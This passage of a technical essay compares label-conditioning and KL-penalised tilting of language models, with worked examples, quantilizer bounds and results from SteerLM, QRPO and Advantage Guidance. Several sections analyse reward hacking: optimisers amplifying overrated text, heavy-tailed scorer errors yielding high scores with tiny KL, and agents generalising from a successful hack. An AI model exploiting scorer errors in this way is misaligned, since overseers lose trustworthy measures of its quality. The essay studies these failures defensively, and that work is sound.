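When tilting is repeated, the strengths add, because $e^{\lambda_1 r}\,e^{\lambda_2 r} = e^{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2) r}$. For normal scores, one tilt of strength 1.79 has the same divergence as a top-fifth token, 1.61 nats. After a second round, the tilted distribution has a mean of 3.59 and a divergence of 6.4 nats, while the truncated one has a mean of 2.15 and a divergence of 3.2 nats. The strengths add only if the KL penalty in each round is measured from the latest model. If it is always measured from the original base distribution, the optimum is the same in every round.

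Repetition reduces the number of samples needed to collect examples for narrow top bins. To collect 1,000 texts from the best 1/3,125 of base text directly, a developer would need about 3.1 million samples. Five rounds of 5,000 samples, keeping the 1,000 in the top fifth each time, take 25,000. Repetition does not improve the trade-off between score and divergence that truncation offers, since two rounds that each keep the top fifth have the same target as one round that keeps the top twenty-fifth.

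Similarly, taking the best of $n$ samples from a best-of-$n$ policy is equivalent to taking the best of $n^2$ samples from the base model. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-$n$, then repeats the process from the improved model. With $n$ of 2 or 4, repeated training gave essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL as single rounds with $n$ of 4, 8 or 16, and its reward kept rising after the single-round rewards had levelled off.

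Quark keeps its old samples, which slows the multiplication. After the first round, half of its pool is base text and half comes from the best fifth of base text. Texts from that best fifth appear at their base frequency in the first half and at five times that frequency in the second, so they are three times as frequent in the whole pool as in base text. The best fifth of the pool is then the best fifteenth of base text, not the best twenty-fifth. If every round adds the same number of samples, training is perfect and there is no KL term, this share of base text after $n$ rounds is $1/\binom{n+4}{4}$. The means in the table are again for standard normal scores.

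| Round | Fresh pool: share of base text | Mean | Retained pool: share of base text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1.40 | 1/5 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 2.15 | 1/15 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 1/125 | 2.74 | 1/35 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1/3,125 | 3.67 | 1/126 | 2.74 |

A retained pool takes five rounds to reach about the same point that fresh pools reach in three, but it keeps a wide range of scores for the lower tokens.

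The same reasoning applies to two of Lu and colleagues' variants. In one, new samples come from the base model, so the pool never improves and the best token still represents the top fifth of base text. In the other, new samples are generated with tokens chosen uniformly at random, so the five bins together reproduce the existing pool, and it doesn't improve either. Both variants should therefore match a single round of labelling. Their toxicity scores were almost equal, at 0.291 and 0.286, though the share of prompts with a toxic sample differed more, at 18 and 11 percent. By this comparison, relabelling improved samples accounts for the further drop in toxicity to 0.194.

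Relabelling also changes what each token means. After the first round with a retained pool, the worst fifth of the pool corresponds to the worst 40 percent of base text, so even the "worst" token stands for better text than before. Lu and colleagues kept training the same model throughout and observed this drift, with toxicity falling over time after all five tokens. Kang and colleagues instead restart from the original weights in every round, so that the network doesn't have to unlearn each label's old meaning.

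Kang and colleagues also found that attempts conditioned on the top label could exceed the best human demonstration. Exact truncation can only select from the base distribution, but a finite set of demonstrations covers only part of that distribution, so new samples can be better than any of them. Kang and colleagues suggest a second cause, that the robot combines fast stages from different demonstrations. Their policy conditions only on recent observations, so it can join the start of one demonstration to the end of another. A language model that conditions on all the preceding text and fits the frequencies exactly does not gain from recombination in this way.

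## What happens when the score is wrong

So far, a higher score has always meant a better text. Real scorers make mistakes, for example by overrating long answers or missing an unfamiliar insult. Write the score as

$$r(x) = g(x) + \eta(x) ,$$

where $g(x)$ is the text's true quality and $\eta(x)$ is the scorer's error. Label noise, which turns a hard bin into a soft one, varies between ratings of the same text. The error $\eta(x)$ is fixed, so the same text gets the same wrong score every time, and averaging repeated ratings doesn't remove it.

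### One overrated text

Suppose scores in the base distribution are standard normal, except for one worthless text with a base probability of 0.0001 and a score of 10. A noise-free "top tenth" token raises this text's probability tenfold, to 0.001. A tilt with λ = 2 multiplies its weight by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so it makes up more than 99.9 percent of samples.

That comparison puts the tilt at a disadvantage, because its KL divergence from the base distribution is 9.2 nats and the token's is 2.3. A KL budget of 2.3 nats would require lowering λ to about 0.87. The flawed text then makes up 29 percent of samples, and the other samples have an average score of 0.87, compared with about 1.75 after the token. The budget prevents a total collapse, but the flawed text is still almost 300 times as common as after the token.

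A KL budget limits rare events only loosely. If a policy raises the probability of an event from $a$ to $b$, its KL divergence from the base distribution is at least

$$b \log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a} .$$

With 2.3 nats of KL divergence, a policy can raise an event's probability from one in ten thousand to 32 percent, or from one in a hundred million to 15 percent. After a "top tenth" token, the probabilities of these events are at most 0.1 percent and one in ten million, respectively.

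The scorer could also make a smaller mistake. The table compares a flawed text that scores 10 with one that scores 2, again with a base probability of 0.0001.

| Target | Probability if it scores 10 | Probability if it scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Top tenth" token | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |
| Tilt with a KL of 2.3 nats | 29% | 0.07% |
| Score token "2.0" | 0 | 1.8% |

Requesting an exact score excludes text with any other score, including absurdly high ones. But only about 0.55 percent of base text gets the printed score "2.0", so requesting that score makes any flawed text that gets it about 180 times as likely. The tilt is the safest of these targets when the scoring error is modest and the most dangerous when it is extreme.

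### The quantilizer bound

The limit on how much a label can amplify a text has a longer history in AI safety. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share $q$ of a base distribution. For texts ranked by score, this is the truncated distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main result: the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as high. In symbols, for any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative,

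$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{top}}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[c] ,$$

because no text becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. The developer doesn't need to know which texts are costly or why the scorer likes them. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this limit on cost.

The bound is only useful if the base distribution is acceptable. If 1 percent of a web corpus is harmful and the scorer puts all of it in the top tenth, 10 percent of samples after a "top tenth" token will be harmful. The bound also covers only the harm each text does on its own. A misleading message that does no damage when sent once may do a lot when a model sends it to a million people. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that their behavior depends heavily on the choice of base distribution.

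The factor of $1/q$ also compounds within a text if each sentence gets its own label, as in the pretraining experiments by Korbak, Shi and colleagues. If half of the possible next sentences receive the label each time, a 20-sentence text can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. A single label for the whole text keeps the factor at $1/q$.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) extends the bound to any reweighting of the base distribution. If each text has weight $L(x)$, the average weight divided by the largest weight replaces $q$. So if the score has a maximum, a tilt also limits how much more likely any text can become. For the six equally likely replies at λ = 0.371, no reply becomes more than 2.1 times as likely. On a judge's scale from 1 to 5 with λ = 2, the limit is $e^8$, or about 3,000 times as likely, which gives little protection.

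### A threshold for a scorer that errs

The bound also yields a rule for choosing the threshold. Let $k$ be the average overrating in the base distribution, where texts with correct or low scores count as zero. After the "top" token, the average overrating is at most $k/q$, so the true quality is at least

$$m(t) - \frac{k}{q(t)} ,$$

where $m(t)$ is the average score above the threshold. Raising the threshold improves this guarantee as long as the mean excess, $m(t) - t$, is larger than $k/q(t)$. This is the mean-excess rule with $k/q$ in place of β. Multiplying both sides by $q$ gives the condition for the best threshold:

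$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\max(r - t,\, 0)] = k .$$

For continuous scores, the left side falls steadily as $t$ rises, so there is a single best threshold even for score distributions where the original rule fails. The guaranteed quality at that threshold equals $t$.

For example, suppose true quality is standard normal and the scorer adds 5 points to a random 1 percent of texts. The average overrating $k$ is 0.05, and the rule gives a threshold of 1.72. The table compares several thresholds with tilts of equal KL.

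| Threshold | Top share | KL (nats) | True quality, token | Overrated, token | True quality, tilt | Overrated, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 1.79 | 1.43 | 6% | 0.88 | 45% |
| 1.72 | 5.2% | 2.95 | 1.72 | 19% | 1.05 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4.50 | 0.44 | 88% | 1.31 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4.77 | 0.30 | over 99% | 1.37 | 90% |

At moderate thresholds, the token does much better than the tilt, because most of the tilt's KL goes toward favoring overrated text. At strict thresholds, the tilt does better. Hardly any accurately scored text scores above 4, so almost all the texts that get the label are overrated, and even slightly below-average ones can get it.

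The tilt still distinguishes between good and bad overrated texts. Its weight factors into $e^{\lambda g(x)}\,e^{\lambda \eta(x)}$, so if the error $\eta$ is independent of true quality $g$, the first factor favors better texts as strongly as it would with a correct score, and the second adds KL divergence without improving quality. This advantage disappears if every overrated text is worthless, as in the example with the single flawed text.

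Gillen also sets $q$ from the scorer's measured reliability, but measures reliability differently. He assumes a limit on how badly estimated quality fits true quality on typical behaviour, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case quality consistent with that limit. The limit can be obtained from held-out data. He credits Taylor with an earlier version in which the limit applies to the average size of the error, and the best policy is always a quantilizer. Under Gillen's limit, the best policy sometimes also cuts off the very top of the distribution, where the estimates are too uncertain.

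A closed bin does the same. In the example above, a token for scores from 2 to 3 gives a true quality of 2.27, compared with 1.65 for a token for scores above 2. The closed bin leaves out most of the overrated texts because the 5 extra points raise their scores above 3.

Requesting an exact score can work well for the same reason, until the requested score is too high. A request for 2.75 gives a true quality of 2.58. A request for 4 gives −0.74, which is worse than the base model. This happens because about 95 percent of texts with a score of 4 are overrated and have a true quality of −1. A user who knows only the scores would see no warning, since every sample scores exactly 4.

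### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can contain the errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. When the discrepancy is long-tailed, optimising the measure can make the true outcome worse.

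A short construction shows why a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a policy usually samples from the base distribution, but with a small probability $b$ it samples from texts that score at least $t$. Its KL divergence is at most $b\log(1/q(t))$, because the KL divergence of a mixture is no more than the average of its parts. Its mean score rises by at least $b\,(t - m_0)$, where $m_0$ is the base mean. To gain $G$ points, it is enough to set $b = G/(t - m_0)$, and the divergence is then at most

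$$G\,\frac{\log(1/q(t))}{t - m_0} .$$

If the share of text above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, this bound goes to zero as $t$ rises. The policy can then gain any number of points with almost no KL divergence.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the share of text scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$. With a threshold of 1,000, a gain of 10 points requires $b \approx 0.0067$ and a KL divergence of at most 0.14 nats. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires at most 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are all errors and true quality is bounded, true quality hardly changes, because almost every sample still comes from the base distribution. To a developer, the large increase in score and tiny KL divergence would look like an excellent result.

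Errors with normal tails are much less harmful. If quality and error are independent and normal, each extra point of score adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true quality, which is one half when their variances are equal. Stricter selection therefore always helps, whether it uses a threshold or a tilt.

With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold $t$ eventually stops improving true quality. If true quality is normal and independent of the error, a text with a score of 1,000 is almost certainly an ordinary text with a very large error, so true quality after the token falls back towards the base average as $t$ rises. But at a fixed top share, the quantilizer bound doesn't depend on the tail if the average overrating is finite.

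How heavy the tails are in practice has to be measured. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) treats a normal distribution as an example of typical reward-model scores for language models, and reports that the rewards in its experiments have a right tail. That is mildly reassuring, but it is hard to learn about rare errors from ordinary samples. Nine out of ten sets of a thousand samples, for example, would not include the text with a score of 10.

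### Ranks instead of scores

A developer can limit the damage from extreme scores by tilting on ranks. Matrenok and colleagues replace each score with the fraction of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores are continuous, these quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalising constant is

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big) .$$

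The method was designed to make $Z$ computable. By the paper's calculation, estimating $Z$ with standard normal rewards and β = 0.1 would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Knowing $Z$ makes it possible to train by regression on single scored answers. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead compare pairs of answers so that $Z$ cancels. On a set of programming problems, the average pass rate was 32.7 percent for the new method, 30.2 percent for DPO and 20.9 percent for the starting model.

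The same formula also limits amplification, though the derivation doesn't need this property. The highest possible rank is 1, so no text becomes more than

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{Z} = \frac{1}{\beta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})}$$

times as likely. At β = 0.2 this is about 5, and for smaller β it is very close to $1/\beta$. The flawed text with a score of 10 then has a probability of only 0.0005, because the scorer's error can move it to the top of the ranking but no further.

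When scores are replaced by ranks, β limits how much any output's probability can be multiplied, just as a top share does. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10, the same as for a "top tenth" token, but the KL divergence is 1.30 nats rather than the token's 2.30. Best-of-10 sampling also has a limit of 10, and its weights are nearly the same as those at β = 0.1.

Converting scores to ranks removes the size of a scoring error but not its effect on the order. If the scorer overrates 1 percent of texts enough to place them above all the correctly scored texts, they can still make up almost 10 percent of samples at β = 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues also allow transformations of the quantile reward, and one that grows without bound at the top ranks would remove this limit on the overrated texts' share.

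Matrenok and colleagues found that models trained with quantile rewards were less biased towards long answers than models trained on preferences, but so were models trained by REBEL, which uses differences between ordinary rewards. They attribute the improvement to using a robust reward model's scores directly instead of converting them into preferences, so it isn't evidence that capping rewards by using ranks reduces length bias.

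### Finding the errors before training

A developer could also pay experts to check some texts and then correct the scorer. *How to post-train on a surrogate*, by Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), is about which texts to check if the target is a tilt. Samples from the base model, the obvious choice, include few of the rare texts that the tilt would amplify.

The paper's simplest model has one good output and $K$ bad ones. The base model produces a bad output with total probability ε, divided equally among the bad outputs, and the scorer wrongly gives each of them γ points more than the good one. Experts correct the score of each output they see. Suppose ε = 0.001, $K = 100$, γ = 1 and λ = 10. The scorer's mean squared error on base samples is 0.004, so it appears accurate. By the paper's theorem, even after experts label 71,000 base samples, at least 72 percent of the tilted model's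 outputs are still bad, with 95 percent confidence, because tilting multiplies the odds of each unchecked bad output relative to the good one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing the texts to check from an "envelope", a distribution that covers every tilt the corrected scorer might lead to. To sample from it, one can first optimise the model against the uncorrected scorer and then favour the optimised model's rarer outputs. In the same example, about 1,500 expert labels are enough to find every bad output with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee assumes that the scorer is close to the truth in a defined sense, which the researchers acknowledge usually can't be verified. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, corrections from envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while corrections from base samples did not.

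Base samples are more informative when the target is capped. If experts check 300 random base texts and find no serious flaw, then with 95 percent confidence, serious flaws occur in less than 1 percent of base text. A "top tenth" token makes any text at most ten times as likely, so serious flaws occur in less than 10 percent of samples after that token, whatever scores the flawed texts received. This inference doesn't work for a tilt on an unbounded score. For a "top thousandth" token, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it is better to check samples generated after the token.

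### The safety argument for conditioning

Several writers on AI safety have argued that conditioning on a good score is safer than maximising the score. Marks (2022) opens *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* with the example of cat pictures. Optimising an image to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model conditioned on the caption "cat" draws an ordinary cat, because its samples still resemble the training data.

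Marks applies the same reasoning to agents trained on human demonstrations. If no demonstrator breaks a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to break one, even if the score doesn't account for vases. He distinguishes three ways to ask for high reward: requesting a fixed reward, requesting a high percentile of past rewards, and sampling with a bias proportional to the exponential of the reward. He prefers the percentile, which he identifies with a quantilizer. The exponential tilt makes him more nervous because it often chooses an action with a very high reward even if that action is rare in the data.

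Steiner's *Take 13* (2022) makes a similar case for language models. He argues that RLHF optimizes for the highest available score, even if that means exploiting human raters' biases, while a model conditioned on a score that people regularly reach exploits those biases less. He concedes that conditioning still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. He also expects conditioning to perform worse, because predicting the whole distribution of rated text is harder.

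The worked examples support this argument only for moderate requests. With 1 percent of texts overrated, the best threshold clearly beat the tilt of equal KL, but the strictest threshold did far worse than the tilt. Requesting an exact score of 4 did worse than making no request at all. Steiner's description of RLHF also fits a small KL penalty better than a large one. Much of the safety comes from keeping the request moderate, and a developer can also moderate a tilt by choosing a larger β or tilting on ranks.

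Marks wants to go beyond human performance by repeatedly adding the agent's own attempts to its training data. The cap then applies separately to each round. With fresh samples and a "top tenth" token, the flawed text that scores 10 rises from 0.01 percent of samples to 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 percent after four rounds. Marks suggests always taking a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human demonstrations. In this example, the flawed text would then reach 100 percent in the sixth round instead of the fourth. He hopes bad behaviour would appear slowly enough for people to notice it and give negative feedback, which is more plausible with a gradual rise than with a jump to 99.9 percent in one step.

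A commenter disputes that the rise would be gradual, arguing that an agent with a good model of its environment could change its strategy after a single successful hack. Marks replies that the agent learns to imitate past episodes with the requested reward, not to obtain that reward by any means. If it remembers 10,000 episodes and aims for the top 5 percent, one hack is one of 500 examples. Marks is right about the ideal target, which would give the hack a probability of 0.2 percent. But the commenter is worried about how a real network generalises from that example, and the quantilizer bound doesn't cover that.

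Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023) point out that one can condition a model only on observations, not on facts. A high score therefore selects texts that looked good to the scorer, including those that fooled it. The same researchers call conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models, but they consider some of the risks potentially fatal, especially that the model may predict the output of a malign AI system without anyone realising. They count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as conditioning too, so their safety claim doesn't favour tokens over tilts. Gillen has since written that most of his work before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is, but this doesn't retract his mathematics.

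A commenter on Gillen's essay raises what may be the most useful objection, that nearly every way of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some set of possible errors, and the KL penalty is no exception. The important question is therefore which errors one expects. For the KL divergence, a standard inequality gives the answer. For any policy π and any β > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta] \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{\eta/\beta}\right] .$$

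A KL budget thus protects against errors whose exponential has a small average under the base distribution, but not against heavy-tailed errors. The quantilizer bound needs only the average error to be small. If errors are normal with standard deviation τ, a budget of 2.3 nats limits the average overrating to 2.1τ, while the quantilizer bound for a top tenth is 4.0τ. For the single flawed text with a score of 10, the KL bound is 3.2 points and the quantilizer bound is only 0.01. Both bounds apply to truncation to the top tenth, but only the KL bound applies to a tilt with the same divergence, unless its score is capped.

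## How closely trained models follow their labels

The target distributions and the bounds on overrated text describe a model that fits its labelled training data exactly. Some real models instead respond too weakly to the label, and others respond strongly but learn the wrong distribution.

### How little of the loss depends on the label

A model that ignores its label has a higher training loss than the best possible model. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the text, which Castillo and colleagues describe. For a label assigned by a fixed rule, this can't exceed the label's entropy, the average of $-\log p(c)$ over the training texts. That entropy is 0.50 nats for a noise-free "top fifth" label, 1.61 nats for five equal bins, and at most 4.80 nats for a scale with 121 levels.

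Suppose a reply is 500 tokens long and the model's loss is 1 nat per token, or 500 nats in total. Ignoring the "top fifth" label then accounts for at most 0.1 percent of the loss. A developer who watches only the loss would probably miss this, even though only a fifth of the samples generated with that label would come from the top fifth of text, instead of all of them.

Training pushes a model harder to follow its labels when each label covers a shorter unit of text. With a separate "top fifth" label on every 25-token sentence, the same calculation gives up to 2 percent. The true figure is lower, because the quality of earlier sentences already predicts much of the next label. The stronger push from shorter units may still be one reason why Korbak, Shi and colleagues got better results from labelling segments than from labelling whole documents.

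### Ignored labels in simulated control

Zhou and Levine measured how well policies follow continuous labels on 20 simulated control tasks. Each label was the estimated advantage of an action. They call a policy aligned if its actions have the advantage given in the label.

On this test, the plain version of the method, which follows Kumar and colleagues' 2019 work, often produced actions of the same quality regardless of the label, especially on the harder and longer tasks. Its actions also often fell short when the label was high. Noisy labels would cause some shortfall even in a perfect model, but this policy was trained on the estimates without added noise.

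Zhou and Levine found a possible reason by calculating the gradient of the training loss, which sets the direction in which training adjusts the network, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The two gradients were nearly parallel, so the network learned almost the same thing from a random label as from the true one.

They then compared how much the action changed with the label and with sampling noise, the random input from which the policy builds an action. They switched the label from the 10th to the 90th percentile of advantage with the noise fixed, and drew new noise with the label fixed at the median. Changing the label moved the action less than half as much as changing the noise, measured by mean squared distance. A policy that follows its label could also produce a small ratio if good and mediocre actions happen to be similar, so the comparison of requested and achieved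 advantage is the stronger evidence.

Consistent with this, requesting higher or lower advantages made practically no difference to how often the plain policy completed its tasks.

### Two remedies in training

The first remedy separates what the label contributes from everything else. Zhou and Levine train a reference network that never sees a label, and a second network that predicts only a correction to it:

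$$v(x_t, s, y) = v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, s) + v_\theta(x_t, s, y) .$$

Here $x_t$ is a partly finished action, $s$ is the situation, $y$ is the label, and $v$ is the direction in which the policy moves the action next. The reference network already accounts for whatever can be predicted from the situation alone, so the second network can reduce the loss mainly by using the label.

Language models have an exact counterpart. By Bayes' rule, the ideal prediction for the next token $v$ after a text so far $h$ and a label $c$ is

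$$\log p(v \mid h, c) = \log p_0(v \mid h) + \log \frac{p(c \mid h, v)}{p(c \mid h)} .$$

The first term is the base model's prediction. The second is the change in the label's log probability from adding one more token to the text. This change is usually small, and an ordinary labelled model has to learn it along with grammar and world knowledge.

Zhou and Levine call the second remedy action imagination. A dataset of continuous situations rarely contains the same situation twice, so the network gets only one action and one label for each and never learns how the action should change with the label. Zhou and Levine therefore draw seven more actions per situation from the reference policy, estimate their advantages and add them to the training data. In the ideal case this leaves the target unchanged, because the extra actions come from the base distribution. But nobody tries out the imagined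 actions, so their labels are only as accurate as the network that estimates the advantages.

Each remedy made the model respond more strongly to the label and succeed more often, and the two together worked best. The label then affected actions more than sampling noise did. Using only three imagined actions gave worse results, while using more than seven improved them little further.

The extra actions also allow advantages to be standardised within each situation, which worked much better than standardising over a training batch or the whole dataset. Another of the paper's baselines conditions on an absolute score, the expected return itself. Its target is always one standard deviation above the dataset's average return, even in situations where no action can achieve that. Across all tasks in the final comparison, it succeeded about 11 percent of the time, far less often than the policy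 that mostly ignored its label.

### Results on 26 tasks

The final comparison added six tasks whose data came from near-expert demonstrations. The data for the other 20 came from scripts that pursued random goals. All methods used the same advantage estimates. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten training runs per task. The overall averages in the last row are calculated from the single-task results.

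| Tasks | Train on positive actions only | Guidance on a positive label | Plain continuous labels | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5) | 75.7 | 84.9 | 91.8 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes (5) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Scene (5) | 89.9 | 92.9 | 91.5 | 86.0 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle (5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 79.3 |
| One block (1) | 75.1 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks (2) | 55.4 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 91.4 |
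| Chamber (3) | 48.7 | 61.8 | 46.3 | 73.3 |
| All 26 | 45.1 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 70.8 |

The first method uses a two-valued label and targets the truncated distribution. The second uses guidance to strengthen the same label, as Frans and colleagues proposed. The third targets a slice. The full method, Advantage Guidance, combines continuous labels, both training remedies, and contrastive guidance, which targets the exponential tilt.

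Advantage Guidance beat guidance on the two-valued label by 20 points on average, but three quarters of that difference comes from the five puzzle tasks. Without them, Advantage Guidance averages 68.7 and the two-valued label 62.4. The two-valued label did better on the scene tasks because of a single task, where it succeeded 77 percent of the time and Advantage Guidance 38 percent.

The table gives little evidence that the two-valued label did worse because it discards information about action quality. Plain continuous labels keep that information and did no better, at 49.2 percent compared with 50.7 for the two-valued label. Only Advantage Guidance had the correction network and the imagined actions, so a fairer comparison would add both to the two-valued label.

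Zhou and Levine also sampled from the policy trained with both remedies by requesting a single high advantage, which should give a slice. This worked about as well as contrastive guidance on the 20 tasks with random-goal data. Contrastive guidance did significantly better only on the six demonstration tasks, because the high advantages requested there lay outside the training data. On most of these tasks, then, training the policy to follow its label made a large difference, while choosing a slice or a tilt as the target made little.

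Their settings also show how far the trained policy is from the formula for the tilt. On the 20 random-goal tasks they contrasted the labels 1 and −1, with label noise of σ = 0.1 and guidance weights between 1 and 2.5. The formula $\lambda = w(y_+ - y_-)/\sigma^2$ gives a tilt of strength 200 to 500 per standard deviation of advantage, which in practice means always taking the best available action. With σ = 0.01 the tilt would be a hundred times stronger at the same weight. Yet the two noise levels gave similar results, and the nonzero weights they tried differed by a factor of about five at most, too little to offset a hundredfold difference. The network's own smoothing between neighbouring labels probably determines the real strength of the tilt. A developer who needs a particular β would therefore have to measure the result rather than rely on the formula.

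These experiments tested control tasks. The plain policy's network had 1.4 million parameters and output a short list of movements. A large language model may follow its labels much better. But a typical text corpus has the same gap as the control data, because it contains only one continuation for each context, and the label contributes just as little to the loss.

### When the objective leads away from the target

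A model can also respond strongly to its training signal and still not match its target. Dymetman shows this for reward maximisation with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens are the same. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35 percent of the time.

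Dymetman trained a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before. Its third token can't depend directly on the first, so it can't represent the truncated distribution, which is the base model restricted to valid sequences. Training used the KL-penalised objective, with a reward of 1 for valid sequences, at several strengths $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

| λ | Probability of the sequence 000 | Entropy (nats) |
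|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 5 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The truncated distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At λ = 5, the trained model produces 000, 111 or 222 in 97 percent of samples, and at higher λ it eventually produces only 000. Its total variation distance from the truncated distribution ends up near 0.67, although another bigram model comes within 0.37. Repeating the experiment with eight random base models gave the same pattern.

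The limits of the bigram model explain only part of this collapse. For such a model to always produce valid sequences, each middle token must lead to only one last token and can therefore follow only one first token. The model can then produce at most three of the nine sequences, so losing six is unavoidable, but losing two more is not. A model that produced 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions would also always be valid, and it would be closer to the base model than one that produces only 000. It would therefore score higher on the penalised objective at every β. The loss of those two sequences comes from the path that gradient ascent took, not from the objective's optimum.

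Dymetman reports a related failure in a model that had no such restriction and could represent the truncated distribution exactly. This model also collapsed at large λ when training started from the base model. The steep reward for validity pulled it towards a single valid sequence before it could spread probability over others. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse.

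Training with a "valid" token amounts to next-token training on the valid sequences. The bigram model with the lowest forward KL from the truncated distribution produces valid sequences only 39 percent of the time, barely more than the base model. Its forward KL is 1.02 nats, of which about 0.94 is leakage and 0.08 is shape, so it mostly writes invalid sequences but keeps nearly the right proportions among the valid ones. After reward maximisation at large λ, the model has the opposite problem, with a forward KL of about 6.3 nats, nearly all of it shape.

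At large λ, training on labels and reward maximisation have almost the same ideal target. Their results differ because each objective penalises a different error and training may not find the objective's optimum. The target alone is therefore not enough to predict what a limited model will write. The main thing to check is how often samples meet the request after training on labels, and how varied they are after reward maximisation.

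### Score tokens in chat models

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied graded labels to chat models. Human raters had scored replies in an open dataset for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The researchers rounded seven of these scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and trained one model to predict them. This model then labelled further conversations, and a second model learned to write replies after a line of text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

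Each digit is a bin. The labelling model always outputs its most probable value, and Dong and colleagues intend this to remove rater noise. It also sharpens the boundaries between bins. Requesting quality 9 is therefore close to truncating the distribution to the top of the scale, and further from tilting it than a request based on the raters' own inconsistent scores would be.

Seven scores with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, but the training data held only about 400,000 conversations, so most combinations never occurred and requests for them have no defined target. When Dong and colleagues generated extra training data, they avoided this problem by requesting only combinations that appeared in the labelled datasets with a quality of 9. The labelling model then scored the new replies, and each was added to the training data with the scores it received rather than the scores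 requested. This step was meant to make the model follow its labels more closely, and it resembles action imagination and the relabelling in Quark.

GPT-4 graded the finished models on 80 prompts. The SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters scored 104 percent of ChatGPT 3.5's total, and a 13-billion-parameter version scored 103 percent. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF on the same human-rated dataset scored 94 percent. These models started from different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. The test also used only one set of requested scores, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0, and the model always wrote its most probable next token. The high grades show that the replies were good, but they don't measure whether a request for a 6 would have produced a reply of that level.

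Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, note that the original method doesn't explicitly enforce the requested scores, and they propose a second stage of training, SteerLM 2.0, that does. Its target is given by the Bayes' rule formula from the start of this discussion, which multiplies the probability of a reply under an ordinary fine-tuned model by the probability that the reply receives the requested label. To get the second probability, they turn the reward model's single score into a distribution over possible labels, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in the middle of the 0-to-4 scale.

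They request a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Because 4 is the highest label, its probability keeps rising with the score, so the target is a soft threshold that doesn't penalise replies for scoring too high. They request a 2 for complexity and verbosity, so the target penalises replies that score above or below 2.

For each prompt, the first model writes ten replies to the request. Each reply $x$ gets the weight

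$$\frac{p_0(x)\, p(c \mid x)}{\pi(x \mid c)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the model that wrote it. If the model already followed its label exactly, all ten weights would be equal and training would change nothing. Unequal weights identify the replies that the model writes too often or too rarely. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking a KL divergence based on these weights during training, which amounts to a measure of how closely a text model follows its label.

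The table compares results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo grades answers to multi-part instructions out of 10, and on two other tests of helpfulness. All models start from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The models in the last two rows were trained on crowd-sourced conversations instead of mostly machine-written ones.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Characters per reply |
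|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 1,497 |
| Labels | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 1,444 |
| Labels, two rounds of SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 1,472 |
| Crowd-sourced data, no labels | 6.75 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 676 |
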